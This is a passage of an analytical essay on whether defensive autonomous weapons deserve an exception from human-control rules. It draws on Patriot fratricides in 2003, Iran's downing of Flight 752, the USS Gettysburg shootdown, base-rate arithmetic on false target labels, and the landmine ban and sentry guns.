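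There was no Iraqi missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own radar as it nears the target and steers into it. The interceptor's radar detected White's jet nearby, and the interceptor hit the jet, killing him.

Central Command, which ran the war, described the decision differently. In a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it stated that two batteries and the headquarters all mistook the jet for a missile, that each one's report made the others more confident, and that the headquarters then ordered two missiles launched. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, according to which the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny".

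So it is disputed whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's version is more detailed and fits what Riggs had reported 13 years earlier. But none of the battalion's electronic recorders worked, so nobody can check his version against recorded data, as Fogarty's investigators did for the Vincennes. In all three versions, nobody checked the label against other data in time.

The soldiers were understandably confident because several stations agreed, but agreement is good evidence only if the stations would not all make the same mistake. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that nearby batteries were picking up each other's radar signals, producing false targets that the computers then matched to real aircraft. If he is right, having more batteries caused more confusion, which the crews mistook for confirmation.

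About 100 miles south, Alpha Battery's screen also showed White's companion, in a second F/A-18, as a missile. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but also had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. The next day Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. These reports come from unnamed soldiers, but they suggest that people can correct the computers if they have time and a reason to doubt what the computers show.

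The investigators did not settle who was to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, yet Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for failing to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the officer had acted as the Army had trained him to.

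### Hawley's findings

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the branch had got into this position. Hawley's team spent months reading the investigators' files, interviewing soldiers and watching crews train.

American batteries had made 11 engagements. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides, or mistaken killings of one's own side. This count appears to leave out the automatic launch at a phantom target on the third day.

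Vane described the problem of vigilance to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at this kind of work because they can't stay alert for long while nothing happens, and when something does happen, they need time to understand it before they can safely intervene. Automation takes away the routine work that would keep them familiar with the situation.

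The crews were also poorly prepared. Hawley reports that the branch's culture was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Tests over the years had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the developers did not fully fix the fault, and the Army did not warn crews about it in training. Crews practised fixed drills instead of judging unclear situations. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

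The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) concluded that Patriot crews in different countries had not shared information about anomalies during the war, and that few soldiers understood how the system's settings affected an air battle. According to Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Hawley calls the result automation bias and traces it mainly to designers, trainers and commanders rather than to the crews. His study is limited because his team worked backwards from two accidents and had no comparison group of better-trained crews. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he may have been inclined to find that he had been right. But he gave that warning 11 years before the accidents, and a technical specialist on the Army's own inquiry told him that he had predicted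 them.

Hawley's most important conclusion for the defensive exception is that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in practice fully automated. The American directive's defensive exemption requires supervision. An official can easily confirm that a battery has a crew and a way to stop an engagement, but it is much harder to establish whether that crew would ever overrule the computer. Hawley complains that decision-makers have sometimes accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as human control.

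Hawley accepts that a crew needs automatic fire when it faces many ballistic missiles at once, and that people who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed.

### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in a joint war, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The order protected pilots, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley judges that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

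Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes as a step back from full automation. The launchers stay ready, but an operator must consent to each engagement. Commanders can therefore check a target again before firing, as they had wanted to in 2003, without the risk that an order to get ready will launch a missile. The Army also accepted that two people in a van were too few and tried a larger control team at battalion level.

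Training improved less. Instructors now teach crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to question its classifications, but as of 2017 the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. In a 2006 operational test of software that the Army had commissioned to fix the problems of 2003, Hawley's team found that mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he was still reporting such incidents in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

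### Why a small error rate was too large

Automatic mode suited Iraq badly because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, according to Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy, though these figures give a ratio closer to 4,600 to 1.

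Let $N$ be the number of friendly flights for each enemy missile, $f$ the chance that the computers label a friendly flight hostile, and $d$ the chance that they correctly label a real missile. The share of hostile labels that are right is

$$\frac{d}{d+Nf}$$

Suppose the computers catch 99% of missiles and mislabel one friendly flight in 1,000 as hostile. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, they would produce about four false hostile labels for every correct one. A crew that always trusted the label would fire on friendly aircraft about four times in five.

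The table shows the share of hostile labels that are correct at several error rates and amounts of friendly traffic, with the detection rate fixed at 99%.

| Friendly flights per enemy missile | One false label in 1,000 flights | One in 20,000 | One in 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 83% | 99% |

So the same computers can be almost perfectly reliable during a heavy missile attack and nearly useless among thousands of friendly jets. The Defense Science Board made this point when it wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and its crews' training to trust the software, suited the heavy attacks that were expected but did not happen.

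The shootdowns match the middle column. Two jets in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and nine of the 11 engagements were correct. But the labels on the screens were far less accurate than the shots. Riggs put the number of false missile tracks before and during the invasion in the hundreds. Even if there were only 200, fewer than one missile symbol in 20 was genuine. This estimate is rough, because some of the tracks date from before the war and several batteries may have recorded the same one. It still suggests that soldiers rejected the great majority of false alarms, and that a battery firing at every symbol would have killed many more airmen.

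A standard of one false label in 400,000 flights also requires a much lower error rate per observation, because batteries can observe the same flight many times. With about 60 batteries in the region, the panel estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If each flight gives the batteries 50 independent chances to make a mistake, the error rate can be no higher than one in 20 million observations.

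### A weapon that met every condition

The American directive did not exist in 2003, but the battery that destroyed the Tornado would have been a strong candidate for its exemption. The battery had a crew who could stop an engagement, and it was defending its own position, that crew and soldiers nearby. Its target appeared to be a munition with nobody aboard, and it had perhaps a minute to act. By the standards of position, target and design, it was a very clear case of defence.

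Even Jones's stricter test, which allows missile defence because it targets no people, would have permitted the battery for its intended use. A government can use such a test to decide which kinds of weapon to build, but the test can't protect an aircrew whose jet appears on the screen as a missile. The battery's operators can apply it only to what they see.

The Army's later rules have the same weakness, because they protect pilots only if Patriot identifies their aircraft correctly. According to Brookings, the Army's air-defence manual lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Neither jet would have counted as an aircraft under these rules, since Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and showed a ballistic missile in place of White's F/A-18.

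A rule based on flight criteria can help if the criteria are narrow. The British board found that Patriot's broad criteria contributed to the Tornado's loss. Narrow criteria offer less protection in a case like White's, because interference can produce a track that meets even those.

### Better software and better IFF

One could reply that these were faults of old equipment. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and urged the Pentagon to fix it. If the software mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as hostile, and a reliable IFF system independently misses one in 100 of those mistakes, both checks fail on only one flight in 100,000. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, 96% of hostile labels would then be correct, compared with 20% without IFF.

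That calculation depends on the two checks failing independently, and in 2003 they did not. The Tornado's failure to answer IFF was one reason the computers classified it as a missile, so a single electrical fault both defeated the IFF check and contributed to the misclassification. In White's case, even a perfect transponder might not have helped, because the missile the system reported did not exist and no aircraft's reply could have identified it.

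Testers also cannot easily prove that new software is good enough. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 400,000, they would need about 1.2 million friendly flights without a mistake, roughly 30 times as many as the coalition flew in those 30 days. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has therefore called for simulators that include realistic numbers of friendly aircraft. But simulators contain only the faults that someone has managed to put into them. In Kuwait, Riggs watched a trainer from Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, explain that he could not reproduce the false tracks for the crews to practise on.

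Commanders can also change the amount of friendly traffic, the other number in the formula. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and a battalion can keep its batteries out of automatic mode except when an attack is likely and few friendly aircraft are near. If there are only ten friendly flights for each missile, software that mislabels one flight in 1,000 is right 99% of the time when it identifies a missile. With 4,000 flights per missile, its error rate would have to be 400 times lower to do as well. But a missile may arrive while the battery is waiting for permission to fire, and people on the ground may die.

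## Air-defence errors since 2014 and the weakening of human control

Air-defence crews have continued to shoot down airliners and friendly jets, often for familiar reasons, even though computers have improved since the Vincennes went to sea in the 1980s and engineers have reworked Patriot since 2003. Where there is good evidence about the newer cases, it shows that a person decided to shoot, not that a machine fired by itself.

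### Flight 752 over Tehran

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in response to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air-defence units were expecting a counter-attack. Bode and Watts recount that a Guards commander later said headquarters had repeatedly told the units that cruise missiles were on their way.

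The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles. During setup, the crew has to align it so that directions on the screen match directions on the ground. According to the South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar*, Iranian investigators found that the alignment was wrong by 107 degrees. A Canadian government team with access to classified intelligence also thought a misalignment likely. In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the team calculated that an error of 105 degrees would have made the airliner seem to come from the south-west, where Iraq is, instead of from the airport to the south-east.

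WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) reports that, according to Iran, the operator told his command of a threat, got no answer and fired, although the rules required an explicit order. The Canadian team distrusted much of what Iran had published but knew of nothing that contradicted this part. It concluded that the operator launched the missiles deliberately and had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target.

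The Tor also has an automatic mode, and Bode and Watts could not establish which mode the crew was using. They inferred that it was manual because Iran said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, and they reasoned that the software would not confuse two things that fly so differently. This is weak evidence by itself, because Patriot's computers showed a ballistic missile where there was only a Navy jet, and Bode and Watts also quote a description of the Tor in which automatic mode targets everything the IFF system does not recognise as friendly. The Canadian finding of a deliberate launch is better evidence that a person chose to fire.

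So autonomy did not cause this shot. The radar gave the operator a false direction only because someone had set it up wrongly. One expert quoted by Bode and Watts thought that the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have been enough to identify it. If the description of automatic mode is right, switching it on beside an international airport would have been even more dangerous.

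The operator had about ten seconds to interpret what he saw, but other people had much longer to prevent the disaster. Nobody had corrected the unit's alignment in its six hours of operation. Iranian leaders had put missile units near the airport on high alert but left the airspace open, and their only precaution was to require military clearance before each take-off. Four other airliners left immediately before Flight 752. Most airliners are out of reach of a short-range weapon at sea, but the Guards had put this one close to a departure route. No American missiles came that night, so any aircraft that a crew labelled as an attacker would have been misidentified.

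### The Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser, which belongs to the same class as the Vincennes and also uses Aegis, was coordinating air defence for the Truman and its escorts. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

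The Truman's aircraft had just carried out the group's first raid on the Houthis in Yemen. The Navy's investigators, quoted by Janes, called the raid a "defensive strike". The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg expected. When the crew of the first jet saw the cruiser launch a missile, they assumed it was aimed at a drone.

Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was faulty. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also unreliable. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly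 before the shots. A radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was partly a software fault affecting Aegis ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies. The sailors on the Gettysburg had much worse data than those on the Vincennes, whose computers correctly showed the airliner's altitude.

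People made mistakes too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team in the control room believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). In 2003, the Patriot batteries' computers classified aircraft as missiles, whereas the Gettysburg's equipment failed to recognise the jets as friendly and the crew concluded that they were hostile.

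The captain decided to fire, and nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis engaged the jets automatically. The investigators judged his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. One was the battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the fight. A voice on the radio had called, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's lawyer had noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, but for almost five minutes the watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

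The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with poor cohesion across the group and a failure on the cruiser to challenge mistakes forcefully. It does not list fatigue, which contributed to the Truman's collision with a merchant ship two months later, an accident the Navy investigated separately.

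The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025 but has not published what other punishments it gave. Because a person had made the decision, investigators could at least compare it with what he knew. Some of the aircrew still felt nobody was being held accountable. They shared their accounts with squadron mates, and one account later appeared on social media.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

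The most recent case shows how quickly people can blame automation. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the losses with the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns while the cause was still unknown.

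The Wall Street Journal soon reported that all three jets had been shot down by a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, not by a missile battery as "air defenses" suggests. It cited three people familiar with the early reports, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). According to The War Zone, the damage to one of the jets was also consistent with an attack by another aircraft. An unverified video appears to show the Kuwaiti pilot firing from close enough to see what the target was.

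If these reports are right, a pilot chose his targets and fired at them, and the incident counts as much against relying on human eyesight as against relying on computers. CENTCOM gave no cause in its statement and promised an investigation, so the case can't yet support either side.

### What Bode and Watts found in 28 systems

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that human control has become "meaningless" when an operator makes the final decision to fire but has no realistic way to check what the computer has told them. They therefore think it is not enough to ask whether a person fired.

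For their 2021 study, Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, 11 defend a wider area, such as Patriot and Tor, and six intercept ballistic missiles. Each entry describes the system's history, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions, but does not score its autonomy. Where they could, Bode and Watts also recorded how quickly each system can go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly need about six seconds. Russia's long-range S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

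Bode and Watts then examined the losses of Flight 655, Flight 752, the two jets that Patriot destroyed, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A Buk missile shot down Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people aboard. The Buk launcher seems to have been operating without its usual command and radar vehicles, and Bode and Watts could not determine how much of the engagement was automatic.

They argue that human control weakens gradually. Engineers give the machine more tasks with each upgrade, until the operator mostly watches and, like the Patriot crews Hawley studied, is badly placed to step in. When there are only seconds to respond to a threat, approving a shot becomes much the same as not stopping it. As armed forces keep using these weapons, such limited supervision becomes what political scientists call a norm, a shared sense of what is acceptable, although no government has openly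 proposed it.

The defensive exception helps weaken human control because it treats air defence as a case that nobody needs to worry about. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested in 2020 that the Phalanx, a ship's gun, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, seemed to operate under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them. But if a chance to intervene within six seconds is meaningful control for a ship's gun, the maker of an attack drone can ask why it isn't enough for the drone. An exception meant for a few defensive weapons would then have lowered the standard for all autonomous weapons.

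Some evidence suggests that governments reason this way. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Watts quotes American diplomats who told the UN talks that states had used autonomous functions in weapons "for decades". A legal requirement for human control can also mean little in practice. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks the law has had only minimal effect on how such systems work.

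The catalogue itself is weaker evidence of a worldwide decline in control. Bode and Watts had to rely on manufacturers' advertising, government fact sheets, press reports and other researchers' work, which describe what a weapon can do. Watts acknowledges that it's generally impossible to tell from such sources what part an operator played in authorising a strike. The response times are also easy to misread, because six seconds is how fast the machine can act, and the crew may have had minutes of warning, as the Stark's crew did.

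Bode and Watts also chose their four case studies because something had gone wrong, so the studies offer no comparison with crews who correctly overruled a computer, as one Patriot battery reportedly did in 2003. Human control has not always weakened, either. After those shootdowns, the Army added a setting that requires an operator to approve each Patriot engagement.

Bode and Watts's narrower claim, that a person can be in charge of a system without being able to check it, is much better supported. The Gettysburg's captain could have refused to fire, but he and his team did not know that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed. Bode and Watts argue that talk of "human error" hides this kind of problem. They have a point, as long as nobody uses it to excuse avoidable mistakes. The Gettysburg's crew could have reported the faults properly, and Iran could have closed its airspace,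 regardless of how their computers performed.

### Whether a person makes the decision better

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how a weapon picks its targets, understand the situation around them and can question its choices. Better training and displays would help with the first two requirements, but no training could give a sailor time to question a Phalanx's choice when a fast missile is two seconds from the ship. Taken literally, their standard would rule out the automatic mode of close-in guns, which the defensive exception was meant to protect.

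They reply that the need for speed is partly self-fulfilling, because armed forces keep automating further in order to react faster. That may be a good reason for governments to slow automation down, but it doesn't help a captain who already has a missile coming at the ship.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic goes further in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), arguing that requiring a person to approve each target can make a weapon less safe. An operator may be too slow, or unable to interpret the information that hundreds of drones are exchanging. Whether requiring approval reduces safety is a question of fact. If a weapon makes fewer mistakes without an operator, it is hard to justify requiring one on safety grounds.

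The answer depends partly on how many enemies and friends are in the air. Suppose the computers correctly label $H$ missiles as hostile and wrongly label $F$ friendly aircraft as hostile. An operator who must approve each shot rejects a share $r$ of the wrong labels, but also blocks, or approves too late, a share $w$ of the correct ones. If each friendly aircraft carries $K$ people and each missile that gets through kills $L$, requiring approval saves lives overall when

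$$rFK > wHL$$

The table uses invented numbers. In it, each aircraft carries two people, each missile that gets through kills 20, and the operator blocks or delays one correct shot in ten.

| Situation | Lives saved by rejecting wrong labels | Lives lost by blocking or delaying correct shots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, 36 wrong labels, operator rejects half of them | 36 | 18 |
| 90 missiles, 36 wrong labels, operator rejects half of them | 36 | 180 |
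| 9 missiles, 36 wrong labels, operator rejects one in 20 | About 4 | 18 |

Human approval is therefore most useful when missiles are few, friendly aircraft are many and the operator can tell them apart. In a mass attack, it may cause more deaths than it prevents. If the operator nearly always agrees with the computer, approval adds delay and hardly any protection.

Davidovic explains how careful engineering can produce such an operator. Developers test a weapon with the people who will operate it. Suppose these operators keep rejecting correct identifications because something on the screen distracts them, such as an object that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the distraction, and the operators agree with the computer more often. Each such change may improve the results, but after many of them the operators have learned to accept the computer's judgement from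 a display designed to make them accept it. They would find it hard to notice a mistake that the developers had not foreseen.

This supports Bode and Watts's suspicion that supervision can be an illusion, but Davidovic draws almost the opposite conclusion. Bode and Watts want to restore real human control, while Davidovic fears that insisting on control will produce only the appearance of it and distract people from other ways of preventing harm, including not using AI for some tasks. Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and describing a group of targets on equally good evidence, even if the targets are people. On that view, defensive weapons need no special exception, because any weapon may run without an operator if it works at least as well that way. Anyone who objects to machines ever killing people will reject this, however accurate the weapon is.

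Neither argument does much to excuse the errors over Tehran and the Red Sea, because people had hours to align the Tor's radar and weeks to deal with the Gettysburg's faulty IFF.

### Counting the interceptions

Failures also get far more attention than successes. A sailor who shoots down a cruise missile may save dozens of people, but no lengthy inquiry establishes what would have happened otherwise. A list of disasters can't show how often these weapons go wrong without a count of the successes.

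According to Air Force Times, a chart in the Gettysburg investigation shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023. If each attempt led to one engagement, and the two shots at the Super Hornets count as a single error, the Navy would have made one such error in about 200 engagements, or 0.5%. That rate would be far lower than Patriot's 18% in 2003.

A rate based on one error is very uncertain, however. Even if the engagements were independent, one error in 200 engagements would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 36 and one in 7,900. Attempted attacks also don't correspond one-to-one with engagements, because some missiles miss without anyone shooting at them, and a crew may fire several times at one target.

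Even an exact total of interceptions would answer only some of the questions in dispute.

| Question | What one would need to count | Why interceptions alone are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| How often are the shots mistaken? | Every engagement, including shots at false targets | They leave out the mistakes |
| How great is the danger to friendly aircraft? | Friendly flights within the weapons' reach | A busy sky creates more chances for error |
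| How many lives do the weapons save? | Attacks that would otherwise have killed people | Some missiles would have missed or landed in the sea |
| Does human approval help? | Errors and missed targets in manual and automatic mode | The total combines both modes |

Governments also have reasons to exaggerate their successes. According to official figures from the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, far more than the congressional panel of 1992 accepted. Bode and Watts attribute part of the gap to the fact that officials counted an interception as a success if the Patriot exploded close enough that it could have destroyed the Scud.

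The comparison between manual and automatic mode matters most for the defensive exception, and interception totals are the least informative evidence about it. If crews approved every shot in the Red Sea, hundreds of successes would be good evidence for having trained crews use computers, but no evidence for letting the computers fire by themselves. The Navy may well be able to make the comparison, since its Aegis ships were already recording their engagements in 1988, but it blacked out many of the conclusions when it released the Gettysburg investigation.

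## Mines and sentry guns

Armed forces buy weapons like the Phalanx and Patriot mainly to shoot down missiles and aircraft, whereas anti-personnel mines and robotic sentry guns guard ground against people on foot. Mines and sentry guns stay where soldiers put them and threaten only people who come close, so they are as defensive in position as a weapon can be. Most states have nonetheless banned anti-personnel mines, and makers of sentry guns emphasise that an operator decides when to fire, which suggests that a defensive role is not enough to justify autonomy.

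### How a mine selects its victim

A mine has a sensor and a single rule for when to explode. The most common kind explodes when something presses on it with enough weight, often about ten kilograms. Others explode when something catches a tripwire. A soldier can set off either kind, and so can a child or a goat. Like a mousetrap, a mine is fully autonomous, although the American directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines.

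The mine can also be set off under the same conditions for as long as its parts last. According to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), some mines still in the ground date from the two world wars.

Governments first tried to regulate mines through the CCW, the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. Under the rules they agreed in May 1996, an army could still lay long-lived anti-personnel mines if it fenced and marked the minefield and had soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall "widespread dismay" at the outcome.

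Canada then invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could block an agreement. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the resulting Ottawa Convention on 3 and 4 December 1997. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations.

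The main reason for the ban was harm to civilians. Campaigners still count the victims every year in the Landmine Monitor. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. That total includes victims of unexploded shells and bombs and does not show how many people were hurt inside properly fenced minefields.

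The treaty bans fewer kinds of mine than its reputation suggests. Its definition covers mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". An army may therefore keep mines that a soldier sets off by hand on seeing the enemy, and mines designed for vehicles. Defensive minefields remain legal as long as no mine is designed to explode on a person without a soldier triggering it.

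The states that banned antipersonnel mines also banned ones that disarm themselves after a few weeks, so the danger to later generations can't be the whole reason for the ban. But they may have wanted a simple rule that nobody could argue their way around.

### The states that left

Russia, China, the United States and South Korea never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. South Korea relies on minefields to slow a North Korean invasion. During the negotiations the United States asked for an exception for Korea, and the other governments refused.

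In 2025 five members of the Mine Ban Treaty that border Russia decided to leave. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 166 members before the exits and has 162 now that Lebanon has joined.

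The five governments justified their withdrawals on defensive grounds. At the launch of the previous year's Landmine Monitor, its editors reported the governments' argument that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had fundamentally changed their security (UN Geneva, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). Finland, for example, has a border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and mines can slow an attacker where there are too few soldiers to stop one. The editors accepted that the withdrawals were legal but called them a retreat from the norm the treaty had established.

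Ukraine could not leave in the same way. If a state is at war when its six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends. The drafters thus allowed no exception for self-defence when a state would most want one. On 21 July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations for the rest of the war, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by Global Rift, argues that Russia's mass use of mines has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". That is a serious complaint about fairness, but mines work the same way for either side, and Russian troops have also used minefields to hold the Ukrainian land they occupied.

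Opponents of the withdrawals point to Lebanon, which joined the treaty on 1 May 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), its government had for years cited the security situation as an obstacle to joining. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, notes that Lebanon joined during the conflict between Hezbollah and Israel and argues that if any state had an excuse to wait, it was Lebanon. Lebanon's decision shows that a government in danger can conclude that the harm mines do outweighs their military value, but it is weak evidence about Finland, which faces a possible land invasion across thinly populated forest and could fence and map its minefields.

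### What the sentry guns can do

A sentry gun is a machine gun on a powered mount with cameras for detecting people. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only three models: Samsung's SGR-A1 and DODAAM's Super aEgis II, both from South Korea, and Rafael's Sentry Tech, from Israel.

All three recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so none can tell a civilian from a soldier. The table lists each one's reported capabilities separately from its known use by armed forces.

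| Gun | What it can detect | Can it fire without an operator? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | People about two miles away by day and one mile at night, and raised arms | Disputed | Trials in Korea, experimental use in Iraq and Afghanistan, since retired |
| Sentry Tech | People near the Gaza fence, with help from drones and ground sensors | Reportedly designed to, but its maker says a person decides | On the Gaza border, with an operator |
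| Super aEgis II | People 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night, and reportedly explosives under clothing | Yes, in one of its modes | Guarding air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, with an operator |

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) collects conflicting reports about the SGR-A1, the robot Walsh had cited. The head of the Samsung team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision to shoot, which suggests that the robot could shoot without a human decision. In 2010 a company spokesman said that it could not fire automatically. Velez-Green thinks the reports of an automatic mode are reliable but adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to one, because of the bad publicity. SIPRI understood that the robot could only alert an operator. Walsh gave its killing range as four kilometres, whereas Velez-Green puts the gun's reach at 800 metres.

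Even the robot's location is uncertain. SIPRI states that no sentry gun ever stood inside the demilitarized zone, because the armistice forbids weapons there. But Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reported that the army had placed armed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the zone. StrategyPage (2020), a less reliable source, describes a Super aEgis II in a concrete tower there that failed to fire in May 2020 when its operators ordered it to.

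DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the order to fire. According to DODAAM, every customer chose that mode. The company has an interest in saying so, but in saying it, it also admits that customers distrusted its original design.

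Rafael says that an operator in a fortified bunker makes the final decision for the guns around Gaza. The journalist Barbara Opall-Rome, cited by TRT World, reported that the army had planned a closed loop that needed no person, but would require a commander's approval until it trusted the sensors and had trained the young soldiers at the screens. If she was right, the army saw human approval as a temporary precaution. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* notes that Israeli arms makers generally describe their partly autonomous products as having an operator in charge, as Rafael does.

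Israel has also put remote-controlled guns in the West Bank. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reports complaints from residents of a refugee camp that the turrets had repeatedly drenched their homes in gas. A soldier fires these guns remotely, so they don't need the defensive exception, though they raise other objections. There appears to be no confirmed case of a sentry gun killing someone without an operator's command.

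### Why defence is not enough

If defence by itself justifies autonomy, it also justifies anti-personnel mines and sentry guns in automatic mode. Most people who support the defensive exception would not want to accept that, so they must name a further condition that the Phalanx meets and these weapons do not. All six weapons below guard something and wait for a target to arrive.

| Weapon | Does a person decide on each shot? | Is a person the target? | How governments treat it |
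|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, against missiles | No | No | Widely accepted |
| Anti-vehicle mine | No | No, but vehicles have crews | Not covered by the Ottawa ban |
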